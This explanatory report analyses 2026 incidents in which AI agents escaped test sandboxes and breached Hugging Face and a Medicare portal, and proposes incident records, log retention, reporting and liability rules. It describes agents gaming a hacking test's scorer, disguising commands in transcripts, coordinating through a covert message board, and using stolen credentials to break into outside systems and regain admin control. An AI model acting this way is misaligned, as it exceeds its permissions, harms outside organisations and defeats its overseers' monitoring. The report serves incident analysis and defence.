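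Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what the agents had done, so it is weaker evidence than catching a new incident would be. A monitor would also not have solved the problem of 27 June, when people received an alert, understood part of what was happening and let the test continue. The warnings about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant failed in much the same way.

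### What the investigators could see

Two reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Redwood did not publish separate findings. Greenblatt's (2026) post on Redwood's site, under the same title, summarises the joint report.

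| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Its own servers, alerts and logs, and files the agents had stored elsewhere | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Period | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Main subject | How the agents got out, what they reached, what OpenAI would change | What the agents did, why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions |
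| Left out | A full review of how staff had responded to alignment incidents | Safeguards, extent of the damage, quality of OpenAI's investigation, planned fixes |

Both reports agree that an internal research model drove most of the attack, that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and that agents coordinated through the package server. They also describe the attack as a by-product of trying to pass the test. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack.

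The two accounts agree, but they are not independent, because METR and Redwood worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI's report drew partly on their work. Hugging Face's own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July is a better outside check on the intrusion, but it can't show what the agents were thinking, which only OpenAI's transcripts recorded.

The outside team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The team had thought that PHASEONE, a word in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it learned on the third visit that the word was part of an agent's name. An investigator who receives only the records a company thinks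 are relevant is likely to adopt some of the company's assumptions.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the joint report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private version. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that they made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

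The most important gap is what caused the behaviour. OpenAI says the agents that started the July board came from a model trained while the earlier board and its route to the internet existed. The model may therefore have learned in training that such behaviour worked. METR and Redwood could not test this because they saw only one transcript from before 6 July and the agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose.

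The two reports also seem to differ about what survived from that period. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage on 5 July, while Wijk and colleagues say that, by OpenAI's account, the rebuild on 6 July erased the old messages. Both could be true if OpenAI emptied the working server but kept a copy. OpenAI can still quote the note of 12 May, which suggests that it kept one.

### What the agents wanted to find

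In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. In August, Wijk and colleagues found instead that most of the agents' effort seemed to go into learning how the test was scored.

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's makers estimate that perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without breaking into the program.

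The agents held back these flags because they had read the published ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag by another route. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer. Some hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. But OpenAI had not included this check, so an agent that submitted a worked-out flag would have passed.

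This is good evidence about the agents' motives because it comes from what they wrote while acting. However, the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The July explanation also had some basis, since some agents did look for solutions to particular tasks. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face has since replaced its claim about answer keys with a weaker one about apparent connections to the tests.

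The agents could work out the answers, so securing the answer key, which test makers usually take most care over, gave little protection. The agents then targeted the scoring method. Developers should therefore keep the scorer's code, its settings and the transcripts of earlier runs, including copies held by outside hosts, out of reach of the tested agents and any server they use. Developers should also randomize the flags for each run so that knowing the method does not reveal the answer.

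The developer should also write the official transcript to a store that agents can't change. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained commands that an agent had disguised as different commands. All those the investigators found were small, obvious trials. The investigators could not rule out subtler cases, and a successful forgery might leave no trace in the transcript.

Hiding the scoring rule completely would not have solved the problem, because the agents acted on a wrong guess about it. An agent with an impossible task has a reason to look for any way to pass. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying a Fortune article, reports that Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that an agent got the same failing mark for admitting failure as for being caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one cause of the behaviour.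 Removing impossible tasks and giving some credit for an honest report of failure would reduce the motive to cheat, and the general scoring rule could then stay public.

### Breaches that developers found later

Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, but the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, did not know that it had been breached. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of e-mails and messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

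| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents entered | 11 to 13 July | 19 June, Canberra time |
| OpenAI identified its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September, by e-mail |
| The public learned | 16 July of the attack, 21 July of its source | Late September |

OpenAI found the Medicare case only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review old training and test runs. It then waited 29 days before e-mailing Services Australia, which runs the portal. The e-mail described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for public tip-offs. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator knew.

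Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying the company has learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself. The portal still had the flaw during the 29-day wait, so anyone else who found it could have used it too.

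Anthropic's cases began earlier, in tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports the company's announcement on 30 July that three of its models had entered three real organisations' systems. Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. One of the models published software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

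Other incidents involved outside testers. According to Dubach, OpenAI later said that cases connected with the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. If a tester uses its own systems, it may hold the network logs while the developer holds the model's internal records, and neither can fully explain an escape alone. They need to agree before the test which records each will keep.

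It is also hard to say how many incidents there were. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. These figures may all be right, because one incident can affect several organisations and an agent can escape a sandbox without getting into anyone else's system. Without an agreed way to count incidents, a rising total could mean more dangerous agents, more careful searching or a wider definition.

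### Whether an earlier warning would have helped

OpenAI could not have warned Anthropic in time to prevent Anthropic's earliest breach, which happened before the first note appeared on OpenAI's server in May. Anthropic might have warned OpenAI, but only if it knew about the breach by then, and it did not publish until after the attack on Hugging Face.

By about 26 May, OpenAI knew enough to issue a short notice that agents were using a package server to leave each other messages and reach the internet. That was 24 days before the Medicare breach and 46 days before agents entered Hugging Face. Other developers could then have checked their own servers. They might well have found something, since Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards in incidents with other companies' agents.

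It is less clear that such a notice would have protected the organisations that OpenAI's agents attacked. The Medicare portal had a separate flaw that nobody could have inferred from a description of OpenAI's server. A warning is more likely to have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI's report shows that agents were already using exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. If Hugging Face had known this, it might have searched its site for others before July, when agents found 14 in a public dataset there. However, OpenAI seems to have worked this out only afterwards, too late to warn Hugging Face.

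OpenAI did tell JFrog about the first server flaw within a day of finding the compromise, but agents escaped through a different flaw two days later. The notice followed normal practice in computer security, where the aim is to get a particular flaw repaired. Other developers would have found it more useful to know that their agents were likely to look for another flaw.

Judging by these dates, OpenAI itself had the best chance of preventing the attack. The responders who recognised the message board in June needed to reach someone who would stop the test, or at least look for other boards before restarting it on 7 July. Sharing the finding with competitors could have helped those companies protect their own systems, but the responders would still have needed to reach someone inside OpenAI.

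### What an incident record should contain

A good record helps the people containing the incident, the organisations it affected and investigators who arrive months later. This report suggests the following contents and access rules, based on what was useful or missing in the 2026 cases.

| Part | What it should show | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Commands, agents' reasoning and messages, network traffic, with a time for every action | Incident staff, and independent investigators on the developer's premises |
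| Model version | The exact version, how its training differed from others, where a locked copy is | Public: name and type. Investigators: training details and supervised tests of the copy |
| Permissions | Tools, credentials and network routes the agent had, and which safeguards were off | Public: general description. Regulators and security staff: exact settings |
| Timeline | When each event happened, and when each team learned of it | Public: dates. Investigators: names |
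| Cause | Software flaws, faults in the task, and human decisions | Public: general cause. Repair teams: any unfixed flaw |
| Fixes | What changed, when, and how someone tested it | Other developers and affected organisations, with a public summary |
| Effects on others | What the agents read, copied or changed | Each affected organisation: its own part in full. Public: totals |
| Corrections | Earlier statements, what replaced them, and why | Public |

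The record needs the dates of both an event and its discovery because they can be months apart. A timeline that began on 11 July would describe the Hugging Face attack accurately but leave out the decision of 27 June. It is also easier to record the time of each action as it happens than to reconstruct it later. OpenAI's transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so the outside investigators had to reconstruct the rest, using 20 exact times to check their method.

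Keeping the model matters because logs record only what the agents did in the circumstances that arose. Investigators may need to run the model again to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, which is sensible for security, but METR and Redwood couldn't question it. Investigators would learn more from a supervised test of the model on an isolated machine than from the logs.

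The entry on fixes should include the behaviour the developer expects each fix to stop, as well as the flaw it closes. In August OpenAI said it was developing a way to end tests automatically if staff did not answer an alert quickly. According to California's complaint, when another agent escaped during training on 20 September, OpenAI detected it within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours. A record that listed only the planned fix would have been falsely reassuring.

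Accounts of an incident will change as investigators learn more, and Dubach argues that this is harmless as long as the corrections are dated. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, for example, OpenAI says it first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Someone who read only the later explanation would not understand why security staff had handled the early alerts.

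### How long to keep the raw logs

The dates of the 2026 incidents give a rough minimum for how long developers should keep raw logs. If OpenAI had deleted its training logs after 30 days, it would have lost the Medicare record on 19 July, before the review that found it. A 90-day limit would have saved it. But the first file that OpenAI knows its agents wrote to the package server dates from 20 April, so the same limit would have deleted its log on 19 July, the day of the alert that exposed the attack. Anthropic also needed almost a year of transcripts to check what had happened while its contractor filters were off.

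Two years therefore seems a reasonable minimum for raw logs of agents that can run commands or reach a network. Once staff link a log to an incident, the developer should keep it for at least five years, the same period the state laws require for redacted text, and longer if a lawsuit or inquiry is still open. The developer should keep the incident summary permanently, because it is small and its lesson may still apply after the model is retired.

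In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said that it was reviewing about 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) of data and spending more than $500,000 a day on the review. The cheapest cloud archives charge roughly $1 per terabyte a month, so storing that much data would cost about $50,000 a month, a tenth of one day's review. Retrieving and securing the data would add to that, but a large developer still can't easily argue that keeping such logs is unaffordable.

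A better argument for deletion is that old logs can be dangerous. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator control. The company should remove such material from working systems and keep the evidence in a separate, encrypted archive that no agent under test can reach. It should also cancel every credential that appears in the logs, since investigators can still study the theft of a password after it stops working.

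Logs can also be useful after the first investigation ends. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing from OpenAI during their six days there, and they still expect that their AI assistants made mistakes they didn't catch. If OpenAI keeps the transcripts, readers who are more patient or have better tools may find something new in them in 2027.

### Databases, regulators and exchanges

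Public databases make incidents easy to find. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020, collects published reports, mostly news articles, and groups those about the same event. Researchers can use it to spot recurring kinds of failure without needing a company's cooperation. But it can list only what somebody has already made public, so it could not have included the Medicare breach until about three months after it happened.

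Early entries can also be wrong. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a similar public monitor, has an AI-generated summary saying that no customer data was stolen. Hugging Face later reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and OpenAI's report describes them downloading a private file from a user's account. People who maintain a database of first reports need to revisit serious cases after the investigation.

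Mandatory reporting can reveal cases that nobody has published, if the definition covers them. The Hugging Face attack arguably met California's definition of a critical safety incident, because agents tried to deceive OpenAI's scoring system in a test designed to measure hacking, not deceit. OpenAI could reply that, as Greenblatt notes, the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, or that the episode did not materially raise catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach hurt nobody and involved no known deception, so it probably fell outside the definition.

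Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The simplest useful rule would require a developer that discovers its agents have entered an organisation's systems to tell that organisation soon afterwards, with whatever facts it has. Telling only a regulator would not be enough, because the affected organisation is the one that can fix the vulnerability. The developer should also send a copy of the report to a single national contact point, because the Medicare e-mail took nine days to get from a public inbox to the officials responsible for a national response.

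Confidential reporting is better suited to what OpenAI saw in May and June, when no outsider had yet noticed any harm. The person on call who let the test continue would be more willing to explain that decision to a body that cannot punish anyone, like the one that collects US pilots' reports. But such a body can only learn what people choose to tell it, and the 2026 cases were too complicated for any one employee to describe fully.

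A shared exchange could spread the lessons faster than a database or a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum already runs one, but only for its members, which do not include Hugging Face. In 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted a proposal for another, called SAFE. Any new exchange should include AI developers and the organisations whose systems agents are likely to enter, such as code hosts and package registries. It should also accept reports of behaviour that involves no software flaw, because reports limited to flaws would have left out the message boards.

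None of these arrangements would establish why the worst incidents happened. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents systematically, and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. The August inquiry showed that this is practical, but OpenAI chose the period, agreed the questions and could redact the result. An official investigator with the power to demand records, as the US has for air crashes, would not need the company's consent, but it would need staff who understand AI training, and they are scarce and expensive.

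### Liability and the victims' privacy

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state claims OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares, and broke the state's unfair competition law. The state is asking for a court order and penalties of $2,500 against each of the two OpenAI defendants for every violation it proves. No court has yet tested the allegations.

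Much of the case may depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a faulty test environment without enough supervision. The records of 27 June and 5 July are obvious evidence for this. OpenAI can answer that it repaired the flaw it had found and did not know about the next one.

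OpenAI's published report could also help the state's case, which may make other companies warier of keeping frank records. US air accident law suggests a partial solution. The official investigators' report on the cause of a crash is not admissible in a lawsuit for damages, but people can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would let an independent investigator write frankly while leaving the logs available to a court. The rule should not protect a company that deletes logs it had a duty to keep, since that would make deleting them the safest choice for the company.

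Responsibility for the Hugging Face attack is also divided. Hugging Face's software had two flaws, users had left credentials exposed, and JFrog's product had its own flaws. These failings do not excuse a developer whose agents broke in, but they could affect how a court divides the cost, so the record should describe each one. Criminal law fits poorly because unauthorised-access offences usually require a person who intended the access. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew the source, and its chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Australia is still considering whether the Medicare breach violated its laws.

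Officials also need accurate records to ask the right questions. A coalition of US state attorneys general has demanded more transparency from OpenAI, but the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the research model was only for internal use. This matters because rules that apply when a model is released would not have prevented this attack.

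The people and companies that the agents attacked have their own interest in secrecy. Agents posted private database records and code from Hugging Face on the message board, so OpenAI's log of the incident contains some of the stolen material. Anyone who gets the whole log, including an outside investigator, may be able to read that material. The developer should move it to a separate encrypted file, keep a description of it in the main record, and let the owner decide whether to have it returned or destroyed once any legal case is over.

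Public reports can usually leave out victims' names without losing the lesson. OpenAI calls one affected company "Organization 1", and METR and Redwood omit search terms that would identify services not yet publicly connected with the attack. A reader can still follow how agents used an outside account to store files. But the affected company needs every detail that concerns it, including which accounts and files the agents touched. The e-mail to Services Australia offered supporting evidence on request. It would have been better to confirm that the e-mail had reached someone with the authority and skill to use the evidence, and then send it without waiting for a request.
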